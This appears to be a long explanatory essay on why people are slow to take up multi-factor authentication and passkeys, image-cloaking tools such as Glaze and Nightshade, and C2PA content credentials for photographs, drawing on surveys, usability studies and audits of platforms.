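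Even firms that start adopting passkeys often haven't finished. Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows* reports that 93% of organisations in another survey had taken some step towards passkeys, but only 13% had deployed them at scale. That survey covered 500 IT and security leaders, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *FIDO Alliance, HID Report Finds Gap Between Enterprise Confidence and Identity Security* (2026).

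### When people have no choice

Carnegie Mellon University introduced Duo, a commercial MFA product, as an option, then required everyone on its payroll to enrol by April 2017. It remained optional for students who weren't on the payroll. *It's not actually that horrible* (Colnago, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) combined the university's login records with two surveys, one of 1,251 people shortly before the deadline and one of 796 people three months after it.

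The first announcement, in a computing newsletter, had little effect. An email from the provost three months later brought a large rise in enrolment among staff and a moderate one among students. By the deadline, about 75% of faculty and staff had enrolled, compared with about 20% of students. Three months after the deadline, about half of the students had enrolled, but that figure includes students with university jobs, who had to enrol.

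Users found Duo annoying but fairly easy to use, and they believed it made their accounts safer. The odds of calling it annoying were about 2.4 times as high for people required to use it as for voluntary users. People who had not yet enrolled expected it to be harder than users found it. Using it may have eased people's concerns, but those who expected few problems may also have enrolled sooner.

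The researchers hoped that a good experience with MFA at work would lead people to protect their private accounts, and 133 respondents did add MFA elsewhere. About 45 of them said Duo had influenced their decision. But of the 663 who did not add it, about 106 said Duo had influenced their decision not to, and many of them described frustrating experiences. By respondents' own account, Duo discouraged more people from adding MFA than it encouraged.

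Half of the people in the second survey said that Duo had at some point interfered with a task, and 42% had been unable to reach their email. In the month of the deadline, Duo accounted for about 24% of all help-desk requests. Twenty respondents complained that Duo could lock them out of their dormitory rooms. The housing office explained that students needed Duo only when setting up the door app on a phone, but students who believed the rumour still had a reason not to enrol.

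People still find Duo annoying after years of practice. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) analysed nine months of Duo records for 2,558 people at the University of California, Irvine, nearly all of them students. Answering a push prompt took 7.8 seconds on average, excluding the slowest 5% of sign-ins. About 4.35% of sign-ins failed because the person did not complete the Duo step, so somebody who signs in twice a day would have one fail roughly every eleven or twelve days. Some of these failures may have been Duo blocking thieves who had the correct password, but this can't be determined from the records. The 57 people who answered a follow-up survey mostly described Duo as easy and annoying, much as the Carnegie Mellon respondents had.

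Researchers know less about people who turn MFA off. Carnegie Mellon students who had enrolled voluntarily could deactivate Duo, but Colnago and colleagues obtained no figures on how many did. Users can also abandon MFA by leaving the service. Reese and colleagues describe earlier interviews with 21 British bank customers, a few of whom had changed banks because they found the code-generating devices too difficult. A bank would count them as lost customers and might never include them in its MFA retention figures.

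### Invitations, automatic enrolment and requirements

A service that wants more users to have MFA can change how it invites them, enrol them itself, or require it. Facebook has tried changing the invitation, the mildest option, by testing different wordings of its notifications. Colnago and colleagues cite two experiments in which videos about the risk of cybercrime made people more willing to use MFA. But people persuaded by an invitation still have to stop what they are doing and complete the setup, and most of the newsletter readers at Carnegie Mellon did not.

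Google began enrolling people in multi-factor authentication automatically in 2021. It could do so because many users had already given it a recovery phone number or signed in to Google on a phone, so they had a second factor without intending to. Automatic enrolment removes the setup and the decision to start. Users still need their phone when Google asks for it, and they can opt out if that is too much trouble.

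In 2023, GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, began requiring MFA of people who contribute code. A developer who refuses can't carry on as before, and leaving would mean giving up projects she shares with others. The requirement also protects other people, because a thief who takes over her account could slip malicious code into software that many people run.

Other services hesitate to go this far because they fear losing customers. That fear may be exaggerated. Colnago and colleagues cite interviews with companies that had introduced MFA, where officials worried about an outcry and about losing users to competitors but reported little resistance, particularly once MFA was mandatory. However, the companies that feared an outcry most may never have introduced MFA, so such interviews would not include them.

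### Approving a thief's sign-in

Enrolment does not protect a user who approves the wrong request. A thief who has her password can try to sign in repeatedly, and each attempt sends a prompt to her phone. She may refuse several and then approve one to make them stop, or because she assumes the system is malfunctioning. She may also approve the first one out of habit from approving her own sign-ins. Security professionals call this MFA fatigue. Of 1,202 organisations in the FIDO Alliance survey that were using or considering passkeys, 39% listed protection against phishing and MFA fatigue among their three main reasons.

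In the Irvine records, users answered a quarter of the prompts within five seconds of entering their password, including the time the prompt took to reach the phone. The fastest answer took 1.15 seconds. This suggests that answering becomes a quick habit. A user who has just typed her password has good reason to answer quickly, but the danger is that she will answer just as quickly when she hasn't typed it.

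How often people approve a thief's sign-in request by mistake is hard to establish. Carnegie Mellon users reported 66 of more than a million sign-in attempts as fraudulent, but people who make this mistake don't report it. In Microsoft's sample of accounts with leaked passwords, push prompts failed about as rarely as app codes. So in 2022 reflexive approval caused no more failures than the weaknesses of typed codes, although attackers who specialise in exploiting it could have changed that since.

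Number matching makes it much harder for users to approve sign-ins out of habit. The sign-in page displays a short number, which the user must enter in the app before she can approve. If a thief started the sign-in, the number is on his screen, so she can't let him in just by tapping "approve". He can still phone her, pretend to be from the IT department and read the number out, or pass it on through a fake sign-in page. The user also loses some of the convenience that made push prompts attractive, because she has to copy digits again.

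### Passkeys: quick to use, harder to recover

Passkeys involve no code for a thief to steal or prompt for a thief to send, and they can also save users time. FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025), the source of the earlier nine-company figures, puts the average passkey sign-in at 8.5 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds for other methods, including emailed and texted codes and logging in through another company's account. Passkey sign-ins succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 63% for the other methods. The companies also reported up to 81% fewer help-desk incidents related to signing in.

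The comparison probably overstates the advantage of passkeys. The companies have an interest in them, and people with a recent phone and no trouble using it are more likely to have set one up. The slower group includes people who had forgotten a password or were using an unfamiliar computer. But if a passkey saves a user even a few seconds over her old method, she gains from it even if nobody ever attacks her. She may not save that time if a password manager already fills in her password, which took about four seconds in the government study of login fatigue.

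Many people cannot switch to passkeys. In June 2026, one in four major apps and services, including Netflix and Spotify, did not support them, according to SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (2026). Instagram offered them only through a linked Facebook account.

Where services do offer passkeys, the remaining problems arise when a user loses or changes a device. A device-bound passkey stays on one phone, computer or security key, so a user who loses that device needs a second passkey or another way to prove who she is. A synced passkey is also available on her other devices through an account with, for example, Apple, Google or a password manager. She can replace a lost phone more easily, but only if she can still get into that account, and she may have to create her passkeys again if she switches to another company's devices.

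Employers worry about these problems too. Among the 1,258 respondents to the FIDO Alliance survey who named technical, legacy or recovery barriers, 39% were concerned that synced passkeys could be exported, 39% were concerned about devices that several employees share, and 33% were concerned about recovery. Yet 89% of all the organisations were confident that they could restore an employee's access after she lost a passkey, and about half of these relied on an administrator to do it. A private person who loses her only phone usually has no administrator who knows her, so she has to prove her identity through a company's recovery system.

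Most services avoid the problem by keeping the password as a way back in, which a thief can also use. Dashlane recommends that services start removing passwords and one-time codes and set a deadline for mandatory passkeys. Few have done so. LY Corporation has announced a spring 2027 deadline for Yahoo Japan users, who will then be better protected against phishing but more dependent on the company's recovery process when they lose a phone.

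## Image cloaking: work on every picture and no sign that it succeeded

An illustrator who cloaks a picture gets back a slightly altered picture and no sign of whether the cloak works. If no imitation of her style appears, she can't tell whether the cloak worked or nobody tried to copy her. An account holder with MFA can see it working, because the service asks for the second proof and turns away anyone who lacks it.

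### How Glaze alters a picture

Someone can copy an illustrator's style by fine-tuning a text-to-image model, which means training it a little further on examples of her work. About twenty pictures are enough, and Shan and colleagues needed less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. During training, a part of the model called a feature extractor converts each picture into a long list of numbers, its features, which capture subject, layout, colour and style together. The model learns to connect these features with the words in the caption, including the artist's name. Glaze alters a picture's pixels so that its features correspond to a different style.

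Glaze first chooses that other style, the target. It averages the features of the artist's pictures and measures how far this average is from those of many other artists and genres (1,119 in the developers' experiments). It discards the nearer half of these candidates and the farthest quarter, then picks one of the rest at random. A style too similar to the artist's would be a poor target, because an untrained eye might not tell the resulting imitation from her own work.

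An image model then repaints her picture in the target style, for instance as an oil painting by Van Gogh, and keeps the subject and composition. The artist never posts the repainted version, which only serves as a guide. Glaze searches for the change to the original that brings its features as close as possible to those of the repainted version without becoming too visible:

minimise distance( F(x + δ), F(S(x, T)) ) subject to visibility(δ) < p

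Here x is the original picture, δ the change to its pixels, F the feature extractor, T the target style, S(x, T) the repainted picture and p the visibility limit. Shan and colleagues measured visibility with LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two pictures look to a person. The program improves δ in 500 small steps, with a penalty whenever the visibility of the change exceeds p.

The original and the repainted version show the same scene and differ mainly in style, so the program concentrates the permitted change on style and not on the outline of a face or the position of a tree. Earlier cloaks altered all features. When the team adapted one of them to paintings, artists rated its protection successful in only 41% of cases.

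The artist posts x + δ and keeps x private. A model fine-tuned on several such pictures connects her name with the target style, or with a mixture of that style and her own. Shan and colleagues argue that even a partial shift is enough, because thick Van Gogh brushstrokes in a realistic portrait make the imitation useless.

### Fawkes and Nightshade

Glaze grew out of Fawkes, which the same laboratory published in 2020 to protect faces. Shan's doctoral thesis, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (2025), explains the method. A user alters the photos she posts so that their features resemble somebody else's. If a company collects these photos and trains a facial recognition model on them, the model associates her with the wrong features and fails to recognise her in an unaltered photo. The protection weakens if the company also trains on unaltered photos of her.

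Artists asked the laboratory in 2022 whether Fawkes could protect their styles, and the researchers at first told them it could not, according to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*. They then built Glaze and, later in 2023, Nightshade, which misleads a model about what a picture shows. A photo of a dog treated with Nightshade still looks like a dog and carries a correct caption, but its features resemble those of a cat. A model trained on enough of these pictures, a few hundred according to Scientific American, draws cats when a user asks for dogs. The damage spreads to related words such as "puppy" and "husky".

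Nightshade does little for the individual who uses it. One illustrator's treated pictures won't spoil a large model, and if many artists together do spoil one, artists who treated nothing benefit just as much. Ben Zhao, who leads the project with Heather Zheng, hopes that the cost of filtering out such pictures will push AI companies to pay for licences. Shan called Nightshade "more leverage" in an interview for ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*. An artist who runs it is contributing to a common cause, so the loss she expects to suffer herself cannot explain why she does it, though it can be her only reason for running Glaze.

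### What artists pay

Cloaking takes many users longer than the few minutes per picture that the developers measured in 2023. Januseva and Zarina (2025), in *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training*, ran Glaze without a strong graphics card and needed two to three hours for each picture, plus an hour for Nightshade, although the pictures were only 512 pixels square. At that speed, Glaze alone would take 40 to 60 hours to process twenty pictures. An artist writing on Proko, an art-teaching site, also reported several hours for one picture with both programs (*How "protected" are we?*). A photographer writing for Fstoppers, however, finished in about four minutes at low intensity. VentureBeat reported that the developers advertised Glaze 2, released in 2024, as faster.

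Three hours of cloaking may take only a few minutes of an artist's attention if she can leave the computer running overnight. But if a client wants to see a sketch online that afternoon, she has to post it late or post it unprotected.

Glaze and Nightshade each need a graphics card with at least five gigabytes of memory to run at a reasonable speed. Some artists draw on a tablet or on paper and don't own a computer with one. The developers offer an online version, WebGlaze, but Januseva and Zarina found it hard to get an invitation. Cara, a social network for artists that bans AI-generated pictures, has built Glaze into its site so that registered users can cloak their work without the hardware.

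The cloak can also spoil the look of the work. At low intensity, the Fstoppers photographer still saw artefacts in the empty parts of a picture, though not in the busy parts. Artists who work with large areas of flat colour therefore get more visible damage for the same protection. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator whom Scientific American interviewed, dislikes the changes but calls them a "necessary sacrifice". Glaze's developers advise users not to resize or compress a cloaked picture, since this weakens the effect, but a painter and photographer commenting on the art blog Muddy Colors noted that uncompressed pictures slow a web page down.

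An artist's hundredth picture takes as long to cloak as her first, whereas a service that asks for a login code can remember the user's laptop and stop asking. Updates add to the work. Glaze moved from version 1.1.1 to 2.0 and then 2.1, each intended to resist imitation better, but a new version improves protection only for the pictures an artist runs through it. To update an old portfolio, she has to find the originals, cloak them again and replace every posted copy. At two hours each, thirty pictures would take 60 hours of computing per update. This doesn't change the copies that other people have already downloaded.

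### The 2023 studies

The strongest evidence for Glaze comes from its developers. Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 participants, most of them professional artists, and asked 151 of them further questions. They trained models to imitate thirteen artists, four living and nine historical, and showed participants four imitations next to four originals. Participants rated how well Glaze had protected the artist on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the two highest ratings as success.

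Without cloaks, participants judged the pictures protected in 4.6% of cases, so the imitations nearly always succeeded. With cloaks, the figure was above 92% under normal conditions and above 85% when the researchers played a copyist who knew about Glaze and tried to get around it. It was also above 92% when they uploaded cloaked pictures to a commercial imitation service without knowing which model it used.

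These results are from 2023. The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model from December 2022, and the developers chose the countermeasures themselves. Participants could also count an imitation as a failure because it was badly drawn. That standard suits an artist who fears losing commissions to convincing copies, but some people may be content with a rough copy.

The study also shows how much damage to their pictures artists would accept. Each participant saw three pairs of originals and cloaked versions and said whether she would post the cloaked one on her own website. At the limit the developers chose, p = 0.05, more than 92% were willing. At p = 0.2, where anyone can see the changes, almost a third still were. Raising the limit to 0.2 increased the rated protection only from 93.3% to 96.1%, so the developers would have lost most of their potential users for less than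 three percentage points of protection. Artists may have been tolerant because they already degrade what they post. More than 80% had used watermarks or low-resolution copies.

An independent test by Januseva and Zarina gave a weaker result. They took twenty of Januseva's unpublished character drawings, protected copies in seven ways, and trained a separate small model on each set. They then asked 71 people, 45 of them artists, how closely the generated pictures resembled the originals and whether they would use each protection. Mist, a rival program, embeds a repeating pattern in a picture to ruin what a model learns from it.

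| Protection | Rated similarity of imitations to the originals | Respondents who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | – |
| Glaze, default | 51% | 38% |
| Glaze, high intensity | 28% | 61% |
| Nightshade | 47% | 45% |
| Nightshade and Glaze | 43% | 48% |
| Mist, default | 17% | 79% |
| Mist, high intensity | 9% | 49% |

Glaze at its default setting barely reduced the similarity. The test covered only one artist, and the imitations were mediocre even without protection, so there was less for a cloak to prevent. Digital illustration with simple shading is also harder for Glaze to protect than painting, but many people who might want Glaze draw this way.

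Most respondents who refused Glaze at its default setting said it protected too little, rather than objecting to how the picture looked. More respondents accepted the high setting, even though its changes are easier to see. With Mist, fewer accepted the high setting than the default, and visible artefacts became the main objection. Respondents seem to have weighed damage against protection, as the break-even test assumes. They could do so because the researchers had measured the protection for them, and artists using these tools at home don't get those figures.

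### Who uses it, and who stops

Estimates of uptake depend heavily on whom researchers ask. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, 169 of the 203 artists surveyed had taken some action because of AI, and 71% of those used Glaze. That is about 120 people, or 59% of the sample, which is more than had heard of robots.txt, a far simpler safeguard. Publicity may explain this, since artists made how-to videos for Glaze and advertised it on Instagram.

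The sample probably overstates uptake among artists in general. The researchers recruited through artists' circles and professional networks, such as private chat groups, where people hear about protective tools from one another, and asked participants to pass the survey on. About two-thirds of the participants considered themselves professional artists, though 87% earned some money from art, and more than half lived in North America. Participants could also tick Glaze as an answer, while Nightshade users had to write theirs in. A tick could mean that someone cloaks every picture or that they tried the program once.

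Two of the six researchers who wrote the paper, Shan and Zhao, built Glaze, so its count is worth comparing with another. Januseva and Zarina surveyed 45 artists, mostly young people they reached through the University of Latvia and its surroundings. Four used Glaze, two used Nightshade and none used Mist. Two-thirds did nothing to protect the work they published, and the rest usually added a watermark or a signature. The sample is small and includes many hobbyists, who have less income to lose. Uptake among working illustrators probably lies somewhere between 9% and 59%, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

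Uptake is low even though many artists want protection. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, more than 97% of artists wanted a way to block AI crawlers from their sites, and 93% were very likely to use one if their hosting company offered it. In the 2023 study, 88% of participants said they would like to use Glaze. The computing time Glaze requires may partly explain the gap between these answers and the four Glaze users in Latvia.

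Nobody appears to have measured how many artists keep using cloaking tools. Downloads keep rising. VentureBeat reported more than 2.3 million for Glaze by March 2024, and the University of Cambridge reported almost nine million for Glaze and Nightshade together in 2025. But these figures don't show how many artists gave up on the tools. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied the acceptance and use of such tools.

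The only evidence left is individual accounts. The Muddy Colors commenter tried Glaze and dropped it because of the rendering time, the artefacts and the advice against compression. The artist on Proko admired the developers' work but wondered whether the effort was worth it. Zakuga still runs every new picture through Nightshade and then Glaze, although a single picture can take hours, and intends to continue for as long as she can. These accounts come from three people who chose to speak in public, so they show that all of these reactions occur, but not how common each is.

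Zakuga's clients had begun to leave her waiting list and use AI-generated images, often ones that resembled her style, so she had seen the harm before she started cloaking. Others may cloak out of conviction. Of the 378 professional artists whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 92% strongly disliked generative AI. Conviction may also explain why 47% of the artists in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* had adopted robots.txt or were interested in doing so, despite widespread doubt that AI companies would obey it.

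### Why the benefit stays uncertain

To find out whether her cloak works, an artist would have to train a model on her own cloaked pictures, as a copyist would. That takes a graphics card and more computing than the cloaking itself. An automatic comparison takes less computing but would not help much. When Januseva and Zarina had software score how similar the imitations were to the originals, one measure gave 95.8% without protection, 95.4% with Glaze at its default setting and 93.9% at its high setting, although people saw a large difference between the last two.

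Even a successful test at home would cover only one model, and a copyist may use another. When Shan and colleagues cloaked pictures with one feature extractor and imitated them with a different one, protection stayed above 90%. But all those extractors were available in 2023, and the artist needs protection against models that do not exist yet.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues objected to face cloaking in 2021 because a user alters a photo only once, before posting it, while a company that has collected the photo can keep it and wait for a better model. When texted codes no longer stop thieves, an account holder can switch to a passkey, which makes her old codes worthless. An artist cannot recall the copies of a picture that other people have saved. If a later model is immune to the cloak, every picture she protected with it becomes usable at once, and her hours of work will only have delayed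 that.

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze against the training method that Radiya-Dixit's team had used against Fawkes and found that protection stayed above 88%. They argue that a weakened cloak may no longer change the single name a facial recognition model gives, whereas a drawing model's finished picture shows every small shift in style. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't apply once somebody removes the cloak. The developers conceded that a future countermeasure could expose art that Glaze had protected.

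Older pictures are another problem because an artist who starts cloaking today has usually been posting for years. In the 2023 study, protection fell to 87% when only a quarter of the copyist's training pictures had cloaks. The developers hoped that the cloaked share would grow as artists posted new work. More than 40% of the artists who already had work online expected to add over 25% to it within a year. More than 81% of artists said that their style had changed during their careers, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their old styles. An established artist with a settled style can't rely on either new work or a change of style to reduce the problem.

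Several groups have since shown that outsiders can strip cloaks from pictures. A first attempt in 2023 partly succeeded with historical styles, but the Glaze developers replied that it failed on contemporary art, which the program mainly exists to protect. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, then found methods that defeated Glaze 1.1.1. They later tested version 2.0 at its highest setting on a cartoonist's work, with the artist's permission. The changes to the pictures were more visible than before, but the protection was no better. One artist is a small sample, but the developers had described cartoons as a strength of the new version.

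The Glaze Project responded with a note acknowledging that the researchers had succeeded against version 1.1 and similar tools, and released version 2.1 with better resistance. An artist who had cloaked her portfolio with version 2.0 would have to cloak it again to get the improvement.

In June 2025, researchers from Cambridge, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio announced LightShed, a program that recognises protected pictures and restores them so that a model can learn from them. It detected Nightshade-treated pictures with 99.98% accuracy. The universities also describe weaknesses in Glaze but give no comparable figure. UTSA's *Researchers show AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk* (2025) reports that the team intends its work as a call for better tools, not an attack on existing ones. Hanna Foerster, the lead researcher, wants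 artists to know that they are still at risk.

The Glaze developers have never promised permanent protection. Their download page and emails have warned since the program's release that future attacks could defeat it. Zhao told Scientific American that digital security "is always a cat-and-mouse game" and expected that other tools would add to the protection and that copyright law would be needed in the long run. The Glaze Project defends the program as help for artists who cannot wait years for courts and legislators. Glaze is free, but its code is closed, which makes the program harder to defeat and harder for outsiders to check.

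This defence is reasonable up to a point. Removing a cloak matters only if a copyist bothers to do it, and someone casually imitating a favourite illustrator may not. A company that trains on millions of pictures has engineers who could do it, but it may not consider a few thousand cloaked pictures worth cleaning. How well a cloak protects an artist therefore depends on who wants her work and how much they want it, and she usually knows neither. Two of the 45 artists in the Latvian survey reported that someone had tried to imitate their style in particular, and others may have had imitators without knowing it.

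### Fitting the cloak to the picture

The developers report average success rates, but an artist needs to know how well a particular picture is protected. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six cloaking methods, each at nine strengths, to 300 artworks ranging from historical paintings to modern digital art. They then trained a model on each protected picture and measured how well it imitated the style. Glaze was not among the six, but the methods work on the same principle. At any given strength, some pictures were well protected and others hardly at all. Pictures that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others.

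An artist who uses one setting for every picture therefore spoils some more than necessary and posts others in the false belief that they are safe. Kang and colleagues built a program called PATINA to reduce both mistakes. It makes one short trial cloak of a picture, measures how existing models respond to it, and predicts the protection from every combination of method and strength. It then recommends the weakest combination that should give the artist the protection she wants. If no combination is likely to do so within her limit on how visible the cloak can be, the program warns her before she posts.

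With the help of five raters, the researchers set their main threshold at the protection score where about half of the imitations had lost the style or become too distorted to use. They compared strategies whose changes to the pictures were equally visible on average. On a measure of style similarity called CSD, the best single setting left 17.8% of artworks below the threshold, and PATINA left 3.8%. The difference was largest for the hardest quarter of the artworks, where the single setting failed on 48% and PATINA on 3%. To get 90% of the artworks past the threshold, PATINA needed changes only about half as visible.

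Simpler ways of adapting the setting brought much of the same gain. A prediction based on a general description of the picture took almost no computing and reduced the share below the threshold to 6.6%. PATINA's own check takes about 28% of the computing needed for one training run, which is still a burden for an artist without a graphics card. Much of the loss under a uniform setting thus comes from treating all pictures alike, which existing tools could correct without a stronger cloak.

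With a stricter threshold, which required about 80% of the imitations to fail, and a looser visibility limit, 34.5% of the artworks fell short under the single setting and 22.8% under PATINA. PATINA's predictor also makes mistakes. On the CSD measure, about 13% of the artworks it predicted would pass the main threshold fell short, compared with 19% for a forecast based on averages alone. Even predictions from an actual training run were wrong for 9.5%, because training the same model twice gives somewhat different imitations. PATINA gives the artist a forecast, which Glaze does not, but the forecast depends on what the copyist does. When Kang and colleagues assumed a copyist who first strips most of the protection from a picture, no setting got many artworks past the threshold, and PATINA could do little more than warn the artist which ones would fail.

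## Content credentials: signing pays only if others keep and show the signature

A cloak is part of a picture's pixels, so it stays in nearly every copy. Content credentials are a separate block of data in the file, and any program that saves a new copy can leave them out. A photographer who signs her pictures therefore depends on software makers, newsrooms and social media platforms to keep the signature, and on somebody to show it to readers.

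### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera calculates a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture. It also records statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the camera model, the time and a note that a sensor captured a real scene. It then signs all of this with a private key:

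signature = sign(private key, [assertions, hash(picture)])

The assertions, the hash and the signature form the manifest, which the camera stores in the picture file. To check the picture, a program called a validator recalculates the hash, tests the signature with the matching public key, and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted ones. If somebody paints a boat into the street, the hash no longer matches, and if they replace the hash too, the signature no longer matches. The check can't reveal whether the caption is true or whether the photographer staged the scene. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis of the C2PA specifications, criticises them for leaving some parts of the file unchecked, so changes there go unnoticed.

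When the photographer crops her picture, it no longer matches the camera's hash, even though she has done nothing wrong. Photoshop and other programs that support the standard add a new manifest that lists the edits, contains a new hash and refers back to the camera's manifest. Programs that don't support the standard may remove the camera's manifest or leave it unchanged, in which case the check fails.

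Keeping the signature intact is harder in the newsroom. The trade publication Kaptur (2026) reported that broadcasters at an April 2026 summit in Toronto presented a map of where the chain from camera to reader breaks. Older tools remove the manifest as a file enters the newsroom's system. Converting the file to another format breaks the hash. The servers that send copies of a website's pictures to readers may leave out the manifest. In most newsrooms, an unbroken chain is currently impossible. Websites also make several sizes of each picture, and IPTC advises publishers to sign every one.

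Next, somebody posts the picture on social media. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip credentials. LinkedIn puts a small "cr" icon on pictures that arrive with valid credentials, and readers can click it to see who signed. But IPTC notes that the copy on LinkedIn's page no longer contains the credentials, so readers can't check them with their own validator.

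| Step | How the signature disappears | Who controls the step |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The camera can't sign, or its owner hasn't set it up | Camera maker and photographer |
| Editing | The program saves the picture without a manifest | Software maker, and the photographer through her choice of program |
| Publication | Newsroom tools strip it, or nobody signs the resized copies | Publisher and its suppliers |
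| Upload | The platform compresses the picture again | Platform |
| Copying | A reader takes a screenshot | Reader |
| Display | The site or browser shows no icon | Publisher, platform or browser maker |

After the editing stage the photographer has no say, unless she also runs the website.

### What a signer pays

A photographer first needs a camera that can sign, and the choice is limited. Leica released the first consumer model in October 2023. Sony opened its system to individuals on 2 December 2026, and it works on ten Sony models, as Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. Canon offers signing only to news organisations. Fujifilm and Panasonic have backed the standard but have not yet released anything.

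On a supported Sony camera she must also register and buy a licence, which costs $24.99 a year (Sony, *Camera Authenticity Solution*, 2026). The camera then signs each still picture automatically. Sony can also check a picture and issue an online report, and she can send the link to a client or add it to a post. The free plan includes one credit a month for these reports. The $7.99-a-month plan includes thirty and brings her yearly total to about $121, including the licence.

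Platforms often strip credentials from pictures, but this doesn't affect these web reports because the evidence is on Sony's site. However, the photographer has to upload each picture, choose what the report discloses and paste the link, and her readers have to follow it. This is practical for a disputed picture or an important client but too tedious to do for every picture.

The certificate that a publisher buys each year covers only its own name. Since the coalition tightened its rules in 2026, a manifest's main signature identifies the camera or program that made the manifest. The publisher adds its name with a second signature, which needs a separate certificate. For the main signature, it can put its own publishing tools through C2PA's approval programme or buy approved software. IPTC lists seven approved products that newsrooms can build into their systems, but knows of only one with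 built-in support for the two-signature method it recommends.

Signing can also expose people. The C2PA specifications let publishers redact sensitive data such as a location, but the World Privacy Forum found that some types of assertion can't be redacted. It also quotes the coalition's analysis of possible harms, in which the coalition concedes that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases. According to IPTC, many tools have not implemented redaction properly.

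Until they do, IPTC advises publishers to remove all credentials just before publication and sign the picture afresh with only the details they are willing to stand behind. This protects a source who filmed soldiers from her window, since the newsroom can verify her identity privately and sign in its own name. But readers then can't trace the picture back to a camera and have to trust the publisher's checks, much as they did before credentials existed.

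### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Signers can lose the benefit of signing even when they make no mistakes. Nikon added signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault on 4 September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get its signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

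Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. It emailed the photographers who had signed up to tell them that the credentials on their pictures were no longer valid and "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Unlike a user who can replace a failed authenticator app and be protected again, a photographer can't go back and photograph last week's event with a working certificate. More than a year later, Nikon had still not restored the service.

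The revocation didn't stop the forgeries either. Validators can check whether a maker has withdrawn a certificate, but PetaPixel found that the available tools did not do so by default, and Horshack's pug still passed. Forgers could therefore keep using revoked credentials with anyone who left a validator on its default settings, even though photographers who were honest about the revocation could no longer rely on theirs.

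### How many signatures reach readers

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that an automated crawl of news sites had found manifests on 15 of 6,845 pictures (0.22%) by 1 July 2026. Thirteen were valid. One picture had changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery network recompresses it, and one certificate had expired.

OpenAI had signed six of the fifteen signed pictures, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. The other four were IPTC's own, from its website. No camera maker was among the signers, although a picture signed by Adobe might contain an earlier camera signature. The crawl can't distinguish pictures that nobody signed from pictures that later lost their signature, so it doesn't show which step fails most often. It does show that a reader browsing these sites would almost never come across a signed photograph.

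There is more evidence about social media, but it mostly concerns a different use of credentials, in which AI companies attach them to generated pictures so that platforms can label the pictures as AI. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested the labelling in 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated pictures and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. In a second audit in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

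These audits test whether platforms recognise AI content, not whether they preserve or display the signature on a real photograph, so a platform could pass them and still discard photographers' credentials. But the failures do show how little the companies had coordinated. IPTC (2026) traced several of them to platforms looking for different data. Instagram seemed to read an older kind of photo metadata and ignore C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but it recognised OpenAI's C2PA data and missed Google's, which was more complex.

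Platforms have improved since then. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) generated 17 pictures and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on 21 September 2026. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), and Instagram labelled 14 of its 17. The test was small and used a different mix of tools from Indicator's, so comparing the two gives only a rough measure of Instagram's progress.

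The researchers then downloaded the posts and looked for the original data. Most of it was gone, except for the marks that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools detect. So platforms read the credentials, use them for their own labels and then discard them. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data for internal purposes without showing it to users. This is bad for a photographer, because the platform benefits from her signature but her readers never see it.

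Publishers can partly remedy the loss of credentials by storing a copy of the manifest in an online database and putting an invisible watermark in the picture that leads back to it. The watermark can survive cropping and screenshots. But IPTC warns that detectors sometimes miss watermarks or report ones that aren't there, and that the databases can be costly to maintain. Adobe's watermarking system, TrustMark, is open for anyone to study, so an attacker can remove its marks and it protects only against accidental loss. That would still help, because most losses along the chain don't involve an attacker. But someone would still have to display the recovered credentials, and the publisher would have an added expense.

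### Each side waits for the other

A camera maker's investment in signing pays off only if publishers use the signatures, and a publisher's investment pays off only if it receives enough signed pictures. For PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, a reporter asked every camera manufacturer why it was hesitating. Many were waiting for news organisations to adopt the system, while news organisations were waiting for more cameras to support it. The reporter also spent two weeks testing a browser extension that displays credentials and found it mostly useless because hardly any photos online had them.

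Each company in this standoff can reasonably conclude, without any hostility, that moving first would cost money and bring little. The photographer is in the weakest position because she can't persuade either side by signing her own pictures.

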